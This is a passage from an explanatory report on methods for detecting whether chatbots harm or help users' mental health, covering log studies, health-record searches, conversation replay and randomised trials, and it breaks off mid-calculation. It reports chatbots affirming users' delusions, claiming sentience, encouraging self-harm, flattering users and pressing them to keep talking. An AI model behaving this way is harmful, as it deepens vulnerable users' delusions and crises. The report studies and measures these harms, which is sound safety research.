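A single case would be suspicious, and the probability of two or more by chance would be about 3 in a million. But the same background rate would produce 900 poisonings a year among a chatbot's 900 million users. The evidence is strong only if the people exposed are those who received the false instruction, not everyone who used the product.

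Other errors could leave similarly clear evidence. A chatbot might tell a user that two medicines are safe together when the combination is known to cause a particular reaction, or give a parent a dose for a child that is ten times too high. Either injury would follow within hours or days, and a hospital test could confirm it. A mental health effect might also leave clear evidence if logs showed the chatbot introducing the same phrase into the delusions of several people who had never met.

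Some claims that a chatbot saved someone's life have the same structure. A chatbot might name a rare emergency, such as the muscle breakdown that one Reddit user described, and a hospital might confirm it that evening. To judge how well the chatbot recognizes such emergencies, a reviewer would also need to know how many people it had sent to hospital with the same warning who turned out to have nothing wrong. Even if every warning had been correct, some of the patients would have gone to hospital anyway as their pain got worse.

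Reports of an averted suicide seldom have any of these features, since nearly everyone survives a suicidal conversation anyway.

### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

Every dose of the Janssen vaccine was meant to be the same, so each new case added to the evidence about one product. Chatbots change between versions, so pooling a year of reports could hide a dangerous version. If a version tripled the risk of some outcome but was available for only four days, the number of cases that year would rise by about 2% (2 × 4/365). Splitting the reports by version would avoid this but leave fewer reports for each version.

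A chatbot's replies also depend on the person using it, whereas what is in a syringe doesn't depend on the infant's health. A user who is becoming delusional may write messages that lead the chatbot to agree with the delusion. People who receive validating replies will then have higher rates of psychosis than other users, even if the replies do no harm. Two people using the same version on the same day may also have such different conversations that it makes little sense to treat them as having had the same exposure.

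AI use also has no standard dose. Counting messages gives a recipe request the same weight as a suicide note, and counting hours includes time spent on homework. Many users have no equivalent of the vaccination date that allowed Murphy and colleagues to find a risk concentrated in a few days. The closest substitutes are the dates when a developer updated their accounts.

Chatbots can leave a timestamped log, which makes them easier to investigate than medicines in one respect. A pill may have left no trace by the time a patient reaches hospital, and doctors often have to rely on the patient's memory of what they took and when. A chatbot log can help connect a particular injury to a particular product, as antibodies did in the Janssen cases. But the antibodies were part of the process that caused the clots, while a log only records what the chatbot wrote, so investigators still have to infer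 how those words affected the reader.

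## Checking a signal against conversation logs and health records

After receiving a report, a developer can read the conversation behind it, search other users' conversations for the same pattern, and compare people who encountered the pattern with people who didn't. Outsiders can rarely do any of this. But a log records only the conversation, so it usually doesn't show whether someone later recovered, went to hospital or died. That information has to come from other sources, such as health and death records.

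### From one report to a search of the logs

Suppose a man tells a developer that its chatbot convinced him he was a prophet, and that he lost his job as a result. Staff need his permission to read his conversations, and should preferably also get his permission to contact him again and to request records from his doctor. If his sister had written instead, they would still need his permission, and he might refuse because he continues to believe he is a prophet. If the user has died, whoever has legal authority over the account would have to give permission.

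Staff then have to find the conversations before they are deleted. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for only a limited time. In the Human Line Project reports, symptoms had lasted a median of four months, so a report could easily arrive after the log has been deleted. A reporting form that asks for permission to preserve the conversations would at least prevent further losses.

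The next step is to define the pattern precisely enough that two readers would apply the definition in the same way. For example, the definition might be that, at least three times in one conversation, the chatbot affirmed as literal truth that the user had a unique spiritual mission. "The chatbot was too agreeable" is too vague. Staff should write the definition using some of the reported conversations and test it on others, because a definition based on a handful of logs will always fit those logs.

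Investigators can then search a random sample of all traffic for the same pattern. If the pattern appears in 80% of the reported cases and 75% of similar conversations in the sample, it does little to explain why these people became ill. If it appears in only 2% of those similar conversations, it deserves a closer look. Investigators can also use the sample to estimate how many people encountered the pattern without reporting anything. If 0.01% of 900 million users encountered it, that would be 90,000 people.

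A random sample of users is still a poor comparison group, because most of them used the chatbot for something quite different from the people in the reports. About 40% of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied were about software development. Fewer than 1% of those had the potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The developer therefore needs to match each reported case with users of a similar age, in the same country, who discussed similar subjects with the same version of the chatbot.

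The people who read the chatbot logs shouldn't know which users reported harm or became ill. If they know, they might see an ordinary compliment from the chatbot as sinister. In India, a committee checked possible cases of bowel obstruction after a rotavirus vaccine was introduced, without knowing which children had received it, according to *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*.

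### Comparing people who became ill with people who didn't

A nested case-control study starts with a known group of users. Researchers find the people in it who had the outcome (cases) and choose several similar people who had not had it by the same date (controls). Reading only these people's conversations is much less work than reading everyone's.

Suppose a developer identifies 100 users who had a first episode of psychosis and picks four controls for each. Reviewers check whether the chatbot affirmed a delusional belief in the month before the episode, or in the same month for the controls:

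| | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirmed a delusional belief | 30 | 40 |
| Chatbot did not | 70 | 360 |
| Total | 100 | 400 |

odds ratio = (30 × 360) / (70 × 40) ≈ 3.9

Because psychosis is rare, this means users who received such replies were about 3.9 times as likely to become psychotic (95% interval about 2.3 to 6.6). A full analysis would also account for the matching.

The result depends on how the developer found the cases. If they came from user reports, families who discovered alarming replies may have been more likely to write in. Suppose the replies have no effect, so that 10% of people with psychosis received them, the same share as among the controls. If families are four times as likely to report an episode when they find such replies, about 31% of the reported cases will have them, and selective reporting alone will produce an odds ratio of 4. Finding the cases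 through hospital records would avoid this problem.

Illness can also affect the chatbot's replies, since someone who is becoming delusional gives it more delusions to affirm. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing controls who also brought a strange new belief to the chatbot, then comparing the replies each person received. But they should be careful about matching cases and controls on hours of use. If the chatbot harms people by keeping them up all night, comparing only people who were up all night would hide some of the harm.

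To test whether a chatbot prevents suicides, researchers can use deaths as the cases, since records can't confirm an averted suicide. Suppose that among users who told a chatbot they planned to die, the chatbot had persuaded 20% of those who later died to contact someone, compared with 40% of the controls. The odds ratio would be about 0.4, as we would expect if such conversations save lives. But the people in the most danger may also be the hardest to persuade, which could produce the same ratio.

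### Comparing people with themselves

Heavy users differ from light users in ways that researchers can't fully measure, such as genes and childhood. A self-controlled design avoids many of these differences by comparing periods in the same person's life.

Suppose 50 users each had one psychiatric admission during a year. Each of them used the chatbot heavily for 10 weeks and lightly for the other 42. If 20 of the admissions happened in heavy weeks and 30 in light weeks, the ratio of the two rates is

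(20 / 10) / (30 / 42) = 2.8

Admissions were 2.8 times as common in a heavy week as in a light one, with a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 4.9. A lifelong vulnerability to psychosis can't explain the difference, because each person was equally vulnerable in both kinds of week.

The design assumes that changes in mood don't drive changes in use, which is probably false. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic (UCSF, 2026). The showers are a symptom, and heavy chatbot use could be one too. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* points out that people in the early stages of a first psychotic episode often consult search engines about their delusions. They can now consult a chatbot instead.

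It helps to date each illness by its first symptoms instead of the admission. Suppose the logs or medical records show that 12 of the 20 people admitted in heavy weeks had developed symptoms in light weeks, before their use rose. There would then be 8 cases in heavy weeks and 42 in light weeks:

(8 / 10) / (42 / 42) = 0.8

The apparent harm has disappeared, and the new interval, about 0.4 to 1.7, is compatible with either a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Even this correction would not account for early signs that nobody noticed.

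Choosing the right period is also difficult. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* reports that some users seem to drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, so the effects of heavy use in March might appear during a week of light use in April. Patients may lose access to their phones in hospital, so researchers should leave those weeks out instead of counting them as light use. Suicide is especially hard to study this way because there are no later weeks to compare.

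A change that users didn't choose, such as a long outage, would be a better test because their moods could not have caused it. Randomly assigning people to different versions of a chatbot would be an even better test.

### Estimating how many cases both sources missed

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

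Suppose a developer's search finds 200 users with a chatbot-related delusion, a support group knows of 100, and 20 people are on both lists. The group has found 10% of the developer's cases. If it has also found 10% of all cases, the total is

(200 × 100) / 20 = 1,000

The two lists contain 280 different people, so about 720 cases are missing from both. Only 20 people appear on both lists, so chance alone would make any total number of cases from roughly 630 to 1,300 plausible.

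The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other. News coverage can easily break this assumption. If families read about "AI psychosis" and contact both the support group and the developer, the overlap grows even though the number of cases hasn't. With 50 people on both lists instead of 20, the estimate falls to 400. Living alone may keep people off both lists, which also makes the estimate too low.

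Lists can also overlap too little. Families who are suing might avoid contacting the developer, for example. Staff may also fail to recognise the same person on both lists, and privacy rules make this more likely. If they identified only 10 of the 20 real matches, the estimate would double to 2,000. The Human Line Project's free-text reports are not publicly available, and Morrin and colleagues will consider requests only for coded data with identifying details removed. This protects the people who wrote in but makes it hard to match them with a developer's users.

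Even with an accurate count of cases, calculating a rate requires the size of the population they came from. Bissantz, Jenke and colleagues had a German register with 1,200 cases of bowel obstruction but still needed to determine the size of that population (*Hospital-based, prospective, multicentre surveillance to determine the incidence of intussusception in children*, 2011).

### What researchers have found in conversation logs

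The closest look at reported cases is a Stanford-led study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). Nineteen people or their families provided conversations from periods when, by their account, a chatbot had caused psychological harm. Some participants answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, which removed identifying details before the researchers saw the logs. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of more than 20,000 messages per person.

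The team used a language model to check each message for 28 features. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its own. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, but people already absorbed in the conversation may also have been more likely to express romantic interest.

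The language model's labels were only moderately reliable. On a test set of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human readers 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57, close to the 0.61 between human readers. For the most sensitive subjects, two researchers read every flagged message. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicide or self-harm and 82 of the 133 flagged for violence towards others.

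The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56.4% of the 69 messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. These figures are good evidence that dangerous replies occurred in real conversations. The paper is less clear about violence, because it gives the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts as 17% in one place and 33.3% in another.

Moore and colleagues can't show which features distinguish harmful conversations from ordinary ones. They excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group, so flattery might be just as common in long conversations with healthy users. They also had almost no diagnoses or information about what happened to people later. Journalists had corroborated some of the stories, and one participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, but for most of the others, the evidence about outcomes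 comes from the participants or their families.

The two sets of Human Line Project data may not be independent, because the same person could have sent in a written report and shared a log. Finding similar themes in both is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. For the same reason, the overlap between them would be a poor basis for estimating how many cases the group never heard about.

Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, chosen at random from one week in December 2025. One version of Claude removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, and a more capable one rated the rest for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could distort someone's beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI.

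| What the conversation contained | Share of conversations | Number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that the user had taken an action against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable | About 0.3% | About 5,000 |

In some of the severe cases, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" to validate users' beliefs that they were being followed or had a divine identity. Some users said they had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of a distorted belief. Others regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and one said "it wasn't me".

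Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because people may not realise what has happened or may never return to tell Claude. That is plausible, but when rates are this low, wrongly flagging even a tiny share of conversations could add more cases than were missed. The 95% interval for adopted beliefs, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts only for random sampling error.

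The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether the 720 conversations with signs of an adopted belief came from 720 people or from a much smaller number who returned every day. If someone received bad advice on Monday and described the consequences in a new conversation on Friday, the researchers couldn't connect the two.

A separate part of the study used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted a distorted belief, but not those in which users had acted against their values, perhaps because those users often expressed regret. A user's praise is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot helped them, because someone who has just adopted a false belief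 may be very grateful for it.

Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. The sharp rise coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the increase continued for months. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any particular model.

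*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a detector that searches a chatbot's replies for eight risky behaviours, rather than trying to infer harm from the conversation. The behaviours include claiming to be conscious, encouraging people to replace human relationships with the chatbot, and promising to agree with whatever the user says. A classifier that needs little compute picks out suspicious replies, and a language model then checks whether each one contains the behaviour. The researchers trained the detector on artificial conversations. On a human-labelled test set, 86% of its flags were correct and it found 76% of the risky behaviours, averaged across the eight types.

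The detector flagged 14.9% of 6,237 replies collected from the people in the Stanford-led study. In WildChat, a large collection of more ordinary conversations, it flagged 1.5% of 10,066 replies. The 1.5% is puzzling, because the combined detector is supposed to reject anything the language model rejects, and the language model alone flagged only 0.4%. The difference between the two groups is large with either figure, but it doesn't show that the behaviours cause delusions, because the groups also differed in the chatbots they used and the subjects they discussed.

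Risky replies also tended to cluster. For example, after the chatbot had asked a user to stay for its own emotional benefit, it was about seven times as likely as usual to do so again in its next reply. A developer could use this pattern to find troubling conversations that no single message would reveal.

Looking only at the chatbot's side of the conversation protects privacy but removes context. The same affectionate sentence may be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. The method also can't find benefits, because none of the eight behaviours is helpful, such as encouraging someone to phone a friend. Akpinar and colleagues say the most important next step is to link these measurements to independent evidence of what happened to users.

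All three studies have this gap. If the software engineer's log had ended after ChatGPT disputed her suicide note, a researcher who saw only the log would have known that the reply was persuasive but not that she survived. Later messages would have shown that she was alive, but silence could mean that she had died, fallen asleep or started using another chatbot.

### What doctors wrote down

Medical records have the opposite problem. They show who became ill, but usually contain little about what a chatbot wrote. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues searched the notes of all 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 alternative spellings. Among more than 10 million notes, they found 181 that used one of these terms, covering 126 patients. They then read the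 notes to see how the patients had used the chatbots:

| What the notes described | Patients | Per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | 38 | 7.0 |
| Apparently constructive use for mental health | 32 | 5.9 |
| Help with practical tasks | 20 | 3.7 |

The possible harms included 11 cases of delusions, 6 of suicidality or self-harm and 5 of eating disorders. Constructive uses included learning about an illness and easing loneliness. About as many patients had possible harms as apparently constructive uses, whereas benefits were far more common in the Reddit forum. But constructive use doesn't mean the patient's health improved, so we can't tell from the table whether chatbots did more good than harm.

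The rates also don't measure how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients. Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, and the notes of only 0.23% of patients mentioned one, which is probably far below the share who used one. A doctor has more reason to write down that ChatGPT supported a delusion than that it helped with a shopping list. The study would also have missed anyone who never needed psychiatric care because a chatbot had helped them.

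Aarhus University's *New research* reports that health record entries describing potentially harmful chatbot use increased over time. In it, Østergaard says that chatbots appear to "contribute significantly" to strengthening some delusions. The entries can support that suspicion, but they don't show how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot. The increase could come from more harm, more users or greater awareness among staff.

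Searching health records by keyword alone can overcount cases. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* identified 73 patients with psychosis at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States whose records mentioned AI between December 2022 and April 2026. Three raters read the notes and classified 28 as having AI psychosis and 17 as having had neutral interactions with AI. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot, and a count based only on keywords would have included them.

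Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 60.7% were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than in the other groups. People early in an illness may be especially vulnerable, but doctors may also ask new patients more about what they were doing when they fell ill. In 64.3% of the cases, raters judged that AI had amplified an existing problem.

Most cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That is weak evidence against the model, because more than half of the study period came after the release and chatbots were becoming more popular. The raters' categories were designed to explain bad outcomes, so the study was not a fair test of whether AI helped anyone.

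Combining logs with medical records can show both a chatbot's contribution to a case and other possible causes, when neither source alone would show both. For example, psychiatrists at UCSF treated a woman who believed she could use a chatbot to contact her dead brother. Her log showed that ChatGPT had warned her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But after she urged it to use "magical realism energy", it told her that digital resurrection tools were "emerging in real life". Her medical history showed that she had barely slept, took prescribed stimulants and was prone to magical thinking.

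*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who arrived at an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. A chatbot appeared to have supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs could explain the start of his illness, but judging from the conversations, the chatbot might have made it worse or delayed his treatment.

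UCSF and Stanford researchers planned a larger study for 2026 to compare patients' chatbot logs with their mental health histories and treatment records. Patients recruited through a clinic can consent and provide their own conversations without the developer's help. To learn whether the chatbot made a difference, the researchers would also need logs from people who didn't become ill, or from patients with a similar illness whose chatbots replied differently.

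### Linking conversations to hospital and death records

Linking conversation logs to health records could supply the missing outcomes for many more people. A developer and a health service would each replace names and dates of birth with codes, using the same secret method. An independent organisation would match the codes and give researchers a file without names. For each person, the file might show when they used the chatbot, whether a classifier had flagged a crisis, how the chatbot responded, and whether a hospital admission or death followed.

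Vaccine researchers already use linked data to check spontaneous reports. After the United States introduced a new rotavirus vaccine in 2006, VAERS received 160 reports of bowel obstruction by September 2007. There were no more reports than expected over the 21 days after vaccination, but they clustered in the first week, a warning sign also seen with RotaShield, an earlier rotavirus vaccine. Researchers turned to the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which combines vaccination records with weekly updates from hospitals and clinics. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* reports no increase in risk among children vaccinated up to May 2008. The reports alone could not have settled whether the risk had risen, though even linked data can't rule out a very small effect.

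Even a linked chatbot study would need a large number of people. Suppose 50,000 people in one country discuss suicidal thoughts with a chatbot in a year. At the death rate of about 0.4% a year used earlier, about 200 of them would die by suicide. If half received one type of reply and half another, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference in death rates between the groups. If only 10% of the users agreed to take part, there would be about 20 deaths, and the rates would have to differ by a factor of about 4 for the same chance of detection.

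Low participation also introduces bias. People in a paranoid state may be the least likely to let anyone link their conversations to their medical records, and people who have died can't consent. Researchers sometimes get permission to use records without asking each person. In the Danish study, the region's legal office waived consent. *Safety study of live, oral human rotavirus vaccine* describes a similar waiver for a US study of another rotavirus vaccine, covering data with identifying details removed. The researchers could compare 57,931 vaccinated infants with much larger groups who had received a different vaccine.

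A chatbot log reveals much more about a person than a vaccination date does. Removing someone's name does little to protect their identity if they have described their job, their divorce and the town where they live. Akpinar and colleagues recommend encrypting the detector's results, restricting access to them and keeping them only for as long as the monitoring requires. A developer could also store the results without the conversations, which would protect users better but prevent researchers from checking a surprising result.

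Privacy law also makes it harder to link conversation logs to health records. The European Union gives health information special legal protection, so researchers need explicit consent or another specific legal basis to use it. In the United States, the main health privacy law covers hospitals and insurers but generally not chatbot companies, so permission to use medical records doesn't determine what the company can share. If users fear that a private conversation could be linked to their hospital records, some may stop confiding in the chatbot, including people it might have helped.

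Some people's conversation logs will be impossible to link to their health records. They may use a false name, share an account or talk to several chatbots. In the US vaccine study, researchers lost track of 13.1% of vaccinated infants because their families left the insurance plan. The loss would probably be larger for chatbots, since people can change products without telling anyone.

### Who gets to see the data

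Companies control almost all the evidence that could confirm or refute a signal. They also have a stake in the result, because evidence of harm could lead to lawsuits or new restrictions, while evidence of saved lives would be good publicity. A company can influence the public's view without falsifying anything, by choosing which questions to study and which results to publish.

Company research is still useful. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, published unflattering findings about Claude, including the rise in disempowerment potential and users' approval of some of the worst conversations. They also released their instructions for classifying conversations, so another developer could repeat the study. But outsiders can't check the results on the same conversations. Researchers who work with donated logs aren't fully independent of the industry either. Moore and colleagues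 received a gift from OpenAI, and OpenAI and Google paid for some of their use of language models.

Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. They also want companies to include borderline cases, in which someone's use looked worrying but led to no reported harm. Researchers need these cases to learn how they differ from the harmful ones. If flattery is equally common in both, it probably didn't cause the crises. Testing claims of rescue requires a similar comparison, so a repository should also include crisis conversations after which nobody reported either harm or benefit.

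Companies have legitimate reasons to hesitate, because borderline cases would include many people who were never in danger, and a leak could expose some of their most private thoughts. A repository could reduce that risk by letting researchers run analyses on a secure computer and take away only the totals. Controlled access can already work on a small scale. Akpinar and colleagues tested their detector on conversations that the Stanford-led team makes available only to approved researchers.

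Shared data would be more useful if companies counted the same things. A study of public AI conversations, summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, recommends reporting crises separately from requests for clinical advice and from general emotional support. With common definitions, researchers could compare products and check whether a safety update had the same effect in other products. They would still need a legal way to link the conversations to hospital and death records, because the companies don't know what happened to most of these users either.

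## Testing a signal by experiment and combining the evidence

Logs and health records can show that people who received a certain kind of reply were more likely to fall ill, but not how the same people would have fared with different replies. Experiments come closer to showing this because they change the chatbot and keep other things equal. The easiest experiments involve no new users. A developer gives a reported conversation to several versions of a model and compares what they write.

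### Replaying reported conversations

Suppose a man reports that a chatbot told him he was a prophet. With his permission, staff can cut the log just before the worrying reply and have the model reply again. They need to do this many times, because a model can reply differently to the same message. If it gives the worrying reply 2% of the time, 100 runs have an 87% chance of producing it at least once. Staff can then try older and newer versions, with memory on and off, and keep the conversation as a test for future updates.

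Developers can also test claims of rescue. If the software engineer shared her log, a developer could rerun the conversation and count how often ChatGPT disputes her suicide note. If it did so in 95 of 100 runs, the behaviour would be worth protecting in the next update. If it did so in only 3, she may have been lucky to get that response.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is probably the largest test built from reported harm. It uses 589 stretches of conversation, most about 20 messages long, from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. At each user message, the tested model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote one reply. The researchers then continued with the original transcript instead of the model's reply, so every model faced the same messages. A language model checked the replies for 16 behaviours,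 such as endorsing a delusion.

| Who wrote the replies | Delusional behaviour | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | Below 1% |

GPT-4o had written about 64% of the original replies, yet it did much better when the researchers reran it. This is mostly what we should expect, because they had picked these conversations for their bad replies. If someone rolls a hundred dice and rerolls only the sixes, most of those will no longer be sixes. A developer who compared GPT-5.4 with the original transcripts would see delusional behaviour fall by 71 percentage points, but about half of that fall also appears when GPT-4o is rerun. It is fairer to compare the two reruns, which showed rates of 50.3% for GPT-4o and 15.6% for GPT-5.4.

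The original products may also have behaved worse than the rerun suggests. Moore and colleagues didn't have the products' hidden instructions or their memory of earlier conversations. They tested models through the programming interface for software developers, which may not behave like the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two directly and notes that researchers almost never test the app.

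The length of the conversation also matters. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. A model could therefore do well on a test based on short extracts but respond badly to someone who has been talking to it for weeks. A model that does well on one behaviour may also do badly on another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rarely endorsed delusions, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

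Replay can show that a model writes dangerous replies to real users' messages, but not that those replies make people ill. It also can't show how a user would have responded to a better reply, because the user wrote their next message in response to the original reply. Moore and colleagues warn that a good score is not evidence that a model is clinically safe. Their transcripts come from the same collection as those in the Stanford-led log study, so the two studies are not independent evidence of how common dangerous replies are.

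Simulated users can respond to what an AI system says, unlike a fixed transcript. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play six fictional people who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. These simulated users held 960 conversations of 20 turns with six products, including Character.AI, where they talked to three characters. Another language model, GPT-5.4, flagged harmful behaviour by the products. The share of conversations with at least five flags was 85% to 93% for the Character.AI characters, 83% for Grok 4.3, 77% for Replika, 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5.

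Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but their review didn't test how accurately GPT-5.4 applied them. GPT-5.4 may also favour GPT-5.5, which comes from the same company. Even so, the gap between the best and worst products is too large for modest judging errors to explain.

The poor result for Replika doesn't refute the reports of the thirty students who credited it with stopping a suicide attempt. They used a 2021 version, and the same app can help some people and harm others. Tests with fictional users can't settle whether the students were right, because no real person's life depends on the replies.

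### Randomised trials and staged releases

A randomised trial assigns people to chatbots at random. Any differences between the groups at the start, including unmeasured ones, are then due to chance. If one group later does worse by more than chance would explain, its chatbot is the likely cause.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran one of the first large trials of this kind, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or open-ended). On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less.

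Neither change is good evidence about ChatGPT, because every group used it. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused the changes. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish, in which students became less lonely over a semester whether or not they had the app, although loneliness fell faster among those who did. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the app with the whole fall.

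The trial's best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so people who were already lonely may have used it more.

The trial also included few people like those in the reports. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports both the trial and an automated analysis of more than 3 million real conversations, in which a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of users have a conversation about suicide each week. At that rate, a random sample of 981 users would include only one or two such people a week. At the world's average suicide rate, we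 would expect fewer than 0.01 suicides during the trial.

Later trials measured mental health more directly. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make it warmer or colder. Warmth made no difference to emotional health, with an estimated effect of 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05).

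That result is precise for the average person, but it could miss a rare, severe harm. If warmth made one person in a thousand worse by three standard deviations and affected nobody else, the average would change by only 0.003 standard deviations.

Results were better for Kai, a chatbot designed for mental health support. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, 2026) assigned 995 distressed students to Kai, group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety on a 21-point scale was about 2 points lower with Kai than on the waiting list. But according to EurekAlert!, Kai also alerts a human team, available at all hours, when it detects acute distress. The results may therefore not apply to a chatbot without human backup.

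The comparison group determines what a trial can show. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* compared a version of Woebot that used generative AI with one that followed fixed rules, to isolate the effect of the generative AI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared Replika with word games, which controls for having something to do each day. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial, with 183 people over 21 days, and reports no overall effect on loneliness.

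Other trials compare a specialised chatbot with ChatGPT. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments only. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with assessments only, and the difference between them was not significant. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that their chatbot reduced depression and anxiety more than ChatGPT did.

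### How trials look for harm

These trials recorded harm in very different ways. In the Kai trial, 4 of 336 chatbot users and 5 of 331 people in group therapy had a minor, temporary increase in distress, and no one had a serious adverse event, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). By the rule of three, the rate of serious events among Kai's users could still be as high as about 1 in 110.

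Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button in every conversation, and participants used it only to report technical problems. This is reassuring about distress that people notice, but someone who is losing touch with reality may not realize there is anything to report.

Automatic alerts can catch some of what participants miss. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which 8% of participants triggered a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided that nobody needed a call. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, the system was set up to alert therapists if the chatbot wrote something potentially harmful, but it sent no alerts. The two systems may have had different triggers, so this difference doesn't show that the second chatbot was safer.

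For a fair comparison, researchers need to define adverse events in advance, ask every group the same questions at the same times, and find out what happened to people who dropped out. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* reports a closely related trial of Israeli students in which only 629 of 977 participants completed the three-month follow-up. A serious event could easily have happened among the other 348.

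Recruiting patients is harder still. A British trial of the chatbot Wysa screened 2,161 people waiting for therapy, but randomised only 76 and then lost contact with 30 of them (*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*). Most trials are also short. The studies of students reviewed in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* lasted between about 7 days and 16 weeks.

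A developer can reach far more people by building a trial into an ordinary update. In a staged release, a new version goes to perhaps 1% of accounts, then 10%, then everyone. If the developer picks the first accounts at random, those still on the old version form a control group. Users who volunteer for the new version may already differ from those who don't.

The developer should assign whole accounts, rather than single conversations, to the old or new version, because otherwise the same person would use both. It should also decide in advance what result would stop the release. Some effects build up over weeks, so it may need to keep a small random group on the old version for months.

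### How many people a trial needs

For a rare event, the number of people each group needs is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rates in the two groups. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose a chatbot raises suicide deaths from 10 to 12 per 100,000 people a year:

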